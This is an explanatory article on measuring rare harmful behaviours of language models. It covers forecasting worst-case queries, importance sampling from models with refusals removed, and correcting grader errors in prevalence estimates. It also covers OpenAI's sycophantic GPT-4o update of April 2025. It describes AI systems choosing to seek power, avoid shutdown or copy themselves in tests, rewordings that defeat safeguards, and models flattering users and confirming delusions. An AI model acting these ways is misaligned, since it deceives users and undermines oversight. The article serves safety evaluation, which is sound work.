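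To test the method on misuse, the researchers chose 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers then calculated how likely several Claude models were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. That is a factor of 900, close to their largest extrapolation, a factor of 1,000.

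They also tested misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With these prompts, the model under test answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here the "worst query" is the system prompt that makes the misaligned option most likely. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

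| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, dangerous substances | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Fitting only the top scores is clearly better than using the bell curve, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the more favourable figure that 86% of misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for the worst query, the proportion was 72%, and for the average error to be as high as 1.7, the other 28% must typically have missed by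 more than a factor of 1,000. The errors leaned towards caution, with the method underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The errors for misaligned choices were very small partly because many system prompts already made the misaligned answer likely, which left little to forecast. On questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

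A probability for one exact sentence also misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key term. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test gave an error of 0.47. But 500 replies cannot measure a probability much below 1 in 500, so these forecasts had far less room to be wrong. When the worst query's probability exceeded 50% only in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

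### When the tail changes shape

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how each assumption can fail. The forecast is too low if risk rises faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if it rises more slowly. Even when the true trend is straight, fitting a line to ten points usually overestimates the risk slightly, which may explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates.

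A missing kind of query is more dangerous because it can make the forecast too low. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an unusual jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training. A random test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries would contain about 20. The line fitted to the test would describe the other queries well but would not account for these.

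Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates with real prompts too. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used for replay, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by a factor of about 60. Both sets came from the same pool at random, so random sampling alone does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

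To address this, they train the model further so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, while blocking changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. However, the training prompts probably have to include the rare kinds that cause trouble, and a developer who already has those prompts can test the model on them directly.

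### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasting the worst query requires good estimates of very small elicitation probabilities, and ordinary sampling needs many replies to produce them. A developer who samples 500 replies to a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will see no failure 95% of the time. Importance sampling, an old statistical method, addresses this problem. The developer draws replies from a different model that fails more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for how much more likely that model was to write it than the model being tested.

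In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model's most likely next piece of text would be one particular target, given prompts from a precisely defined distribution. Importance sampling over prompts did better than the extrapolation methods they tried. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same setting for probabilities between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Its method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, six successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance, give a one-in-a-million event.

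Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole replies. Let *p* be the model under test, *q* the less safe version, and *h*(*x*) equal 1 if a grader labels reply *x* harmful and 0 otherwise. For *k* replies drawn from *q* to the same query *c*, the estimate is

(1/*k*) ∑ *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *c*)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *c*).

Suppose the less safe version writes ten replies and four are harmful. For each harmful reply, the developer divides the probability that the original model would write it by the probability that the less safe version would. If the four ratios are 0.001, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0002, they add up to 0.002, and dividing by the ten replies gives an elicitation probability of 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate, ten replies from the original model would almost never include a harmful one.

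A single reply with a large ratio can distort the estimate. If the first ratio were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the estimate would be 50 times higher. Large ratios occur when the less safe version rarely writes a kind of reply that is common among the original's harmful replies, so the method works well only if the two models fail in similar ways.

To build a less safe version of a model, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusing, and partly removed it. They kept the result close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities, or by letting the less safe version write only the start of a reply. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings expected to give the steadiest estimates. With 1,000 replies per request, the results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies,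 and overall they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, though they tested each with only 20 leading questions and two models.

The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies, which are too few to reveal much about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and they left out requests for which those replies contained no failure. Some of their estimates are much smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion, and nobody has confirmed that the method is accurate at that scale. The researchers also studied only single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

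Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in rollouts, or sampled replies, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They mix the next-word scores of the original model with those of a less safe version that has had its refusals removed. A setting α controls the mixture, from 0 for the modified version to 1 for the original. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, once the mixture complied less than half the time. If a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line gives a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original.

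The factor of 30 describes a narrower result than the title suggests. The researchers took harmful prompts that one small model, Qwen 3 4B, had refused 100 times in a row and tried to predict which would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted the prompts as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many replies, but a method can sort prompts well without estimating each one's success rate accurately. Their method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison does not settle which approach is better, because they drew the importance samples directly from a version of the model with refusals removed, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to reduce error.

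### From test queries to live traffic

None of these four teams compared a forecast with failure rates in a live product. Jones and colleagues checked theirs against larger sets of queries a model had written from the same instructions, and the two studies of less safe models checked their estimates against more samples from the same model. Schwarzer and Niekum ran open models on old prompts from real people. OpenAI checked its deployment simulation forecasts against live traffic, but those forecasts concern failures common enough to count in a replay.

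Live queries will also differ from test queries in ways that enlarging the test set does not capture. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. In a follow-up check of 100 requests, the model gave a harmful reply within 100 attempts to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. The elicitation probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently.

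Attackers make this worse because they do not choose their queries at random. Forecasting the worst of *n* queries assumes the queries are independent, but an attacker who gets a partial answer will build on it. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt. Pernice and Aranguri suggest treating a whole automated attack, including one that spans several turns, as a single pass-or-fail trial and estimating how often it succeeds. That would include some adaptation, but they have not tested it, and people could still invent a technique that the automated attacker never tries.

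For ordinary users, a staged rollout could reduce both the mismatch and how far the forecast has to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with users' real queries. Going from 1% of traffic to all of it is a hundredfold increase, well within the range of ratios they tested, although the numbers of queries would be far larger. But at 500 samples each, a million queries would require 500 million extra replies, so a developer would have to stop sampling most queries early and concentrate on the few that might belong in the top ten.

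## Measuring rare behaviour in live conversations

Once an update reaches users, a developer can count how often a behaviour occurs in the real product, on current requests, instead of forecasting it. But people can't read millions of replies, so an automated grader has to label them. When a harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases it finds.

A harm metric might track replies that confirm a user's delusion, for instance by agreeing that a neighbour is sending coded messages through the television. To measure how often this happens, a team has to define the behaviour, sample traffic, grade the sample, check some of the grades by hand, correct for the grader's errors and calculate an uncertainty interval.

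### From a definition to a count

The team starts with a taxonomy, a guide that defines which replies count as the behaviour being measured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, rated a similar behaviour on four levels, including mild (failing to correct a mistaken statistic), moderate (validating a questionable belief) and severe (confirming a delusion). For the same model, a team that counts only severe cases will report a lower rate than one that also counts moderate cases.

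Experts also disagree about individual replies. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating replies to users in distress agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

Scores can also change when the model has not. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, reports that the August version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of a new test on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 68.8% for the same version. OpenAI had warned that the test might change. A developer comparing two versions of a model therefore has to grade both with the same taxonomy and grader.

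Next, the team samples turns at random from each version and runs the grader on them. People then label a subset, preferably without seeing the grader's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it doesn't flag.

### Why false flags dominate

Suppose 5 in every 100,000 replies confirm a delusion, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 100,000 replies, it flags an average of 4.5 of the 5 bad ones, along with about 100 acceptable ones. If an update doubles the rate of bad replies, the grader flags an average of 9 bad replies and still about 100 acceptable ones. The total number of flags rises by only about 4%, from 104.5 to 109.

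Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, handles this problem. They write the flagged share as

*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ),

where θ is the true prevalence, *r* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate, or one minus the specificity. When θ is tiny, *p* is close to *f* whatever the harm is doing. Missed cases can only remove part of a small number, while false flags can multiply it, so Pinterest writes its grader's instructions mainly to keep false flags down.

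False flags also make the estimate noisier. In a sample of a million turns, a perfect grader would find about 50 cases, giving a 95% interval of roughly 5 ± 1.4 per 100,000. With the imperfect grader, the interval widens to about 5 ± 7 per 100,000, even if the team knows the grader's error rates exactly.

An A/B test removes some of the bias. If the grader wrongly flags 100 acceptable replies per 100,000 from both versions, those flags cancel when the team subtracts one rate from the other. But the grader may not make the same mistakes on both versions. If a warmer tone in the new version raises the false flags from 100 to 104.5 per 100,000, the measured difference is the same as if the harm had doubled.

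When GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. GPT-5.5 also seemed to fabricate facts more often in replayed conversations. OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details caused false flags, possibly more for one model than for the other. For example, if the software removes a name the user gave, the name may look fabricated when it appears in the reply.

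### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can rearrange the equation to recover the true prevalence:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, *p* is 0.001045, so the numerator is 0.000045 and the denominator is 0.899. The result is 5 per 100,000, which is the true rate.

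However, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, and the team has to estimate both. If the team estimates specificity from the hand-labelled subset as 99.91% instead of 99.9%, the corrected prevalence is 16 per 100,000, while an estimate of 99.89% gives about −6, which is impossible. Even with 100,000 hand-labelled acceptable replies, the corrected figure would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 11 per 100,000, more than twice the true rate. Reducing the standard error to about 1 per 100,000 would take roughly ten million hand labels.

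With too few labels, corrected rates can fall below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits language models that recommend products and films and sometimes invent titles. For one film catalogue, it estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), but a zero produced this way is not evidence that the behaviour is absent.

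The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing, because no formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, the grader detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns and raised no flags in one batch. A developer that sees no flags in an A/B test therefore needs separate evidence that the grader can detect the harm.

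Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate to its staff and applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the delusion example, the false positive rate is about 96% of the measured prevalence. Any interval around a corrected rate should reflect uncertainty about the grader as well as chance in sampling conversations. Many published intervals reflect only sampling, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives one that reflects both.

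### Grading in two stages

For a rare harm, checking the flagged replies is usually better than estimating specificity from a random subset. In the example, a million turns produce about 1,045 flags, few enough for people to read. If the readers confirm 45, dividing by the 90% sensitivity gives 50 cases, or 5 per 100,000, with an interval of about ±1.5. The false flags no longer affect the estimate if the readers judge correctly.

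If reading the flagged replies would take too long or intrude on users' privacy, a stronger model can check them instead. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true cases and rejects 99% of the false ones. Of the 104.5 flags per 100,000 turns, it would keep about 4.3 true and one false. Doubling the rate of harm would then raise the number of remaining flags by about 81%, compared with 4% without the second check. But the replies that the first grader wrongly flagged are likely to be difficult for the second as well. If the second rejects only 90% of the false flags, doubling the rate of harm raises the number by 30%.

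Neither method recovers cases that the initial grader missed. Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the rest. They found that the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so this step alone may have lowered the published rates by about a tenth.

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires examples of the harm, which are rare. OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour by coding agents caught nearly every case in two artificial tests. It caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious, but 69% of 63 borderline ones. If staff found the real transcripts with the help of an earlier monitor, these figures may be too high, because the sample would exclude cases that every monitor misses.

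### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

A team can find more cases with the same number of labels by dividing traffic into groups, or strata, and sampling the riskier ones more heavily. It then weights each sampled turn by the number of turns it represents, so that oversampling the risky groups does not inflate the overall rate.

Suppose a day's 10 million turns include 500 replies that confirm a delusion, and a classifier that takes little compute marks 100,000 turns as risky, including 400 of the 500 cases. The team labels 10,000 of the risky turns and 10,000 of the remaining 9.9 million. For simplicity, assume the labels are correct. The team should find about 40 cases among the risky turns it labels. Each represents ten turns, which gives an estimate of 400 cases among all the risky turns. A plain random sample of 20,000 turns would contain about one case.

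The other 100 cases make the daily estimate unstable. Each turn sampled from the low-risk traffic represents 990 turns, and the sample contains a case on only about one day in ten. The estimated total is around 400 on most days and about 1,390 on the others. The average over many days is correct, but a team watching a three-day test might miss a real increase or overreact to a single reply.

Pinterest selects items with a probability roughly proportional to their number of views multiplied by a risk score, which avoids a sharp boundary between strata. It adds a small constant to the score so that low-scoring items can still be selected. Over a year of daily runs, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as selecting by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated versions that gave more weight to the risk score. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times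 wider than using the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

With 50,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a 6% change in one policy area from one week to the next. That precision requires far more cases than a very rare chatbot harm would provide. If a harm occurred in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 50,000 would contain fewer than 30 cases, even if the sampling method were eleven times better at finding them than random selection. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check how common violations are on its platform.

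Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes prevalence estimates based on human labels. It samples more heavily from the parts of its services where violations are more likely, and may have two people review an item and a third settle disagreements. It normally reports a range, such as 18 to 20 views per 10,000. For very rare violations, it gives only an upper limit and warns that a small change in that limit may not reflect a real change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that AI tools would help measure prevalence in the company's next reports. If those tools make different mistakes from the human reviewers, the published rates could change without any change in what people see.

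### Distressed users and bad replies

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health emergency or heavy emotional attachment.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, explicit signs | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
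| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At that scale, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may "change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users change. It adds that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on numbers this low, and that it has to accept some false flags to catch enough of the real cases. It gives no intervals or error rates for its graders. Its message-level estimate for psychosis or mania is 0.01%, and a grader with 99.99% specificity would flag that share of messages even if no ChatGPT user had either condition.

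These percentages measure how many users seem to be in distress, which is different from how often the model harms them. The prevalence of bad replies is

share of turns that are sensitive × share of sensitive turns that get a bad reply.

If 10 in 100,000 turns show signs of psychosis or mania and a tenth of those get a bad reply, the harm occurs once in 100,000 turns. An update can change either share. If users find a new model easier to confide in, such turns might rise to 15 in 100,000 while the share with bad replies falls to 8%. The model would respond better to these turns, but bad replies would rise by a fifth, to 1.2 in 100,000 turns. A developer who measures only one of the two shares could reach the wrong conclusion about the update.

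OpenAI reports how the share of replies falling short of its standards changed, but not the share itself. It estimates that these replies became about 65% less common in difficult mental health conversations than with the August version of GPT-5, and 80% less common in conversations involving emotional reliance. For conversations about self-harm and suicide, it also reports a 65% fall, which it attributes to added safeguards as well as the new model. Without the actual shares, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many distressed users still get a bad reply.

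The size of the improvement also depends on the test. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, an automated grader judged 92% of the new version's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the old one. Bad replies therefore fell by 89% on this test, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 65% for live traffic. Clinicians found 39% fewer bad replies, but they compared the new version with the older GPT-4o. The live estimate is the most relevant to actual users, but OpenAI does not report using a randomised comparison, so changes in who used ChatGPT may have contributed to the fall.

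### Measurements during A/B tests

The GPT-5.1 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model's release in November 2025, is unusual in reporting measurements from an A/B test. OpenAI tested Instant, which usually replies quickly, and Thinking, which reasons for longer. The table compares each version with its immediate predecessor. The offline scores are the share of replies that passed a deliberately difficult test, and the last column summarises OpenAI's early measurements with live users.

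| Behaviour and version | Offline score, old → new | Early live result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 94.4% → 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | 46.6% → 68.4% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 98.6% → 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 81.2% → 78.5% | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm, Instant | Intent: 89.3% → 90.9%; instructions: 94.3% → 95.0% | No change, low confidence |
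| Self-harm, Thinking | Intent: 95.9% → 95.8%; instructions: 97.9% → 95.0% | Better, low confidence |

OpenAI attributes the low confidence to the rarity of bad replies and the small size of its A/B tests. It does not publish the rates or the number of users, so outsiders cannot tell how large a deterioration the tests could have missed.

The offline and live results moved in the same direction in only two of the six comparisons. Both can still be accurate when they differ, because the offline conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, which the new model has to recover from. A model could get worse at those while improving in the shorter conversations that most users have. Both measures suggested that the Instant version had become worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI released it, said it was investigating, and noted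 that the model still did better than the August version.

In 2026, OpenAI published less detail about its online experiments. Its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but that OpenAI "did not observe an increase" in bad replies during online experiments. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the same for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Neither card gives a rate, an interval or a sample size for the online results.

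If a test is small, finding no increase in a harm is weak evidence that the harm hasn't become more common. At one bad reply per 100,000 turns, a million turns would contain about ten. An update that made the harm 50% more common would add only about five, which random variation could easily hide. In both cards, OpenAI promises to investigate why the offline and online results differ. Platformer, a technology newsletter, had hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within a year of the October estimates to show whether the harms had become less common, but neither card includes such data.

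### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study conversations, which lets researchers look for patterns without reading individual chats. A language model labels each conversation and describes the relevant behaviour. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group for the researchers without quoting users.

Sharma and colleagues used Clio to search 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over important personal decisions. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. In about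 one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability.

An average over all traffic doesn't show which topics carry the most risk. Around 40% of conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. If an update attracted more programmers, the overall rate could fall even if the model's advice about relationships became worse.

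In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but it does not include the grader's errors. A grader with 99.95% specificity would flag about 0.05% of conversations even if no user had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers report that over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but this is weak evidence that the severe category is accurate, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. They warn against treating the rates as precise. The true rate of adopted beliefs could also be higher, since many people never return to tell the chatbot what they did.

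The summaries also showed that the grader, which was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, wrongly flagged users who told Claude to call them "Master". Reading summaries can reveal systematic errors like this without anyone reading private conversations, although the researchers found that the summaries did not always describe the chats accurately.

To study changes over time, the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps longer than other conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the new models. The people who left ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Running the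 same grader during an A/B test at release could have separated these explanations from an effect of the new models.

### Conversations that the sample leaves out

A prevalence estimate applies only to the traffic that the developer can sample. Sharma and colleagues studied consumer accounts, which excludes business customers and companies that connect their own software to Claude through its API. They also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent. Meta's figures exclude private messages, and OpenAI's live rates for GPT-5.4 excluded business customers.

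If a share *e* of all turns falls outside the sample, the overall prevalence is

(1 − *e*) × rate inside the sample + *e* × rate outside it.

Suppose a developer can sample only 90% of its traffic, and publishes the rate it measures there, 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns. If the rate in the other 10% is 20 per 100,000, the overall rate is 6.5 per 100,000, which is 30% higher than the published rate. Sampling more conversations from the 90% would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

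The direction of the error depends on which conversations are excluded. People may choose a temporary chat, which stays out of their saved history, to discuss something embarrassing or frightening. Excluding those chats could therefore miss a disproportionate share of mental health crises and make their estimated rate across all traffic too low. Excluding an office assistant that mostly summarises documents would make the estimate too high. API use is especially varied. One customer may run a tool that sorts invoices, while another runs a companion app with its own system prompt and without safeguards like ChatGPT's.

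An A/B test with the same exclusions for both versions can fairly compare the remaining conversations, as long as the update does not change which conversations remain. Suppose the test excludes temporary chats, and a new model makes people more willing to discuss painful subjects in them. The harm metric might then stay flat or even fall while the number of harmful replies rises. Even if the developer cannot read those chats, it can compare how many turns each version handles in them. A difference would suggest that the two samples no longer represent the same kinds of conversation.

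## User-approval metrics and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can run an A/B test correctly and still approve a harmful update if the test measures only whether users like the new version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have corrected them. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

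### Changes to the model

OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to prompts, several reward signals score the replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, engineers added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory from earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If each change weakened that signal only slightly, testing them one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

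### Test results and the decision to launch

OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The small A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

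*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes that test in more detail. Engineers created many candidate versions and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say how large these differences were.

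The two accounts disagree about how clear the internal warnings were. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees who spoke to the reporters said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had already identified the behaviour and could have counted instances of it in the conversations from its A/B test. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

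OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It did not announce the update in detail because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained publicly about the flattery. By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. The service had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement.

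The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG, which became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic.

### Why a larger test would not have helped

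When a harmful behaviour pleases users, an approval metric rises as the harm becomes more common. Suppose users approve of 60% of ordinary replies. In 1 of every 100 replies, the user is wrong about something important. A candid answer in these cases also earns approval 60% of the time, but a flattering one earns it 80% of the time. If an update raises the share of flattering answers in these cases from 10% to 40%, harmful replies increase from 1 to 4 per 1,000, and the approval rate rises from 60.02% to 60.08%.

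With 100,000 rated replies from each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval would be about ±0.43 percentage points, so the test would probably show no clear change. With ten million from each, the interval would shrink to about ±0.04 points, and the team could be confident that users preferred the update. That conclusion would be correct, but it would make the team more likely to release the harmful version. More data reduces random error but does not make approval a better measure of harm.

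The April A/B test was also not an independent check on the new reward signal, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then used the rates of each to help judge it. A model trained to earn approval should do well on that measure whether it has become more useful or merely more flattering. Choosing among several candidates makes this worse, because if they differ only in how much they flatter, the one with the highest approval will tend to be the most flattering.

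### Experiments on sycophantic replies

Controlled studies support this explanation, although the size of the effect depends on what people compare. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a personal conflict in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds.

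Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return for similar advice. After the live conversations, those who used the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. An A/B test based on ratings and return visits would favour the sycophantic model.

Asking users whether a model is biased might not reveal the problem either. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it than when they believed a person had, but this did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement.

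These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, a larger contrast than a developer would usually test. The researchers had no neutral condition because they had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people intended to do after one session, not whether they came back. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with sycophantic, neutral and challenging systems and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% under an even split. The people who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

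*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), based on two large user studies of everyday tasks, found instead that participants did not rate deliberately sycophantic versions of a model significantly differently from the ordinary version. But they found a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the others, even though it was more accurate when users pushed back. In such tasks, adding flattery might not raise approval scores, but trying to remove existing flattery would lower them. Similarly, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

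Approval data does not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets in which people had compared replies. The preferred replies were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Pressure towards sycophancy therefore seems to be concentrated in particular subjects and situations, so an average over all traffic can hide it.

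### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. Its first statement had proposed giving more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might correct for flattery that people soon tire of, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who depends on a chatbot may remain satisfied for months.

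OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, includes a harm metric that had been missing in April. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies and found that sycophancy was less common with the main GPT-5 model than with the most recent GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline sycophancy score fell by a similar proportion, from 0.145 to 0.052.

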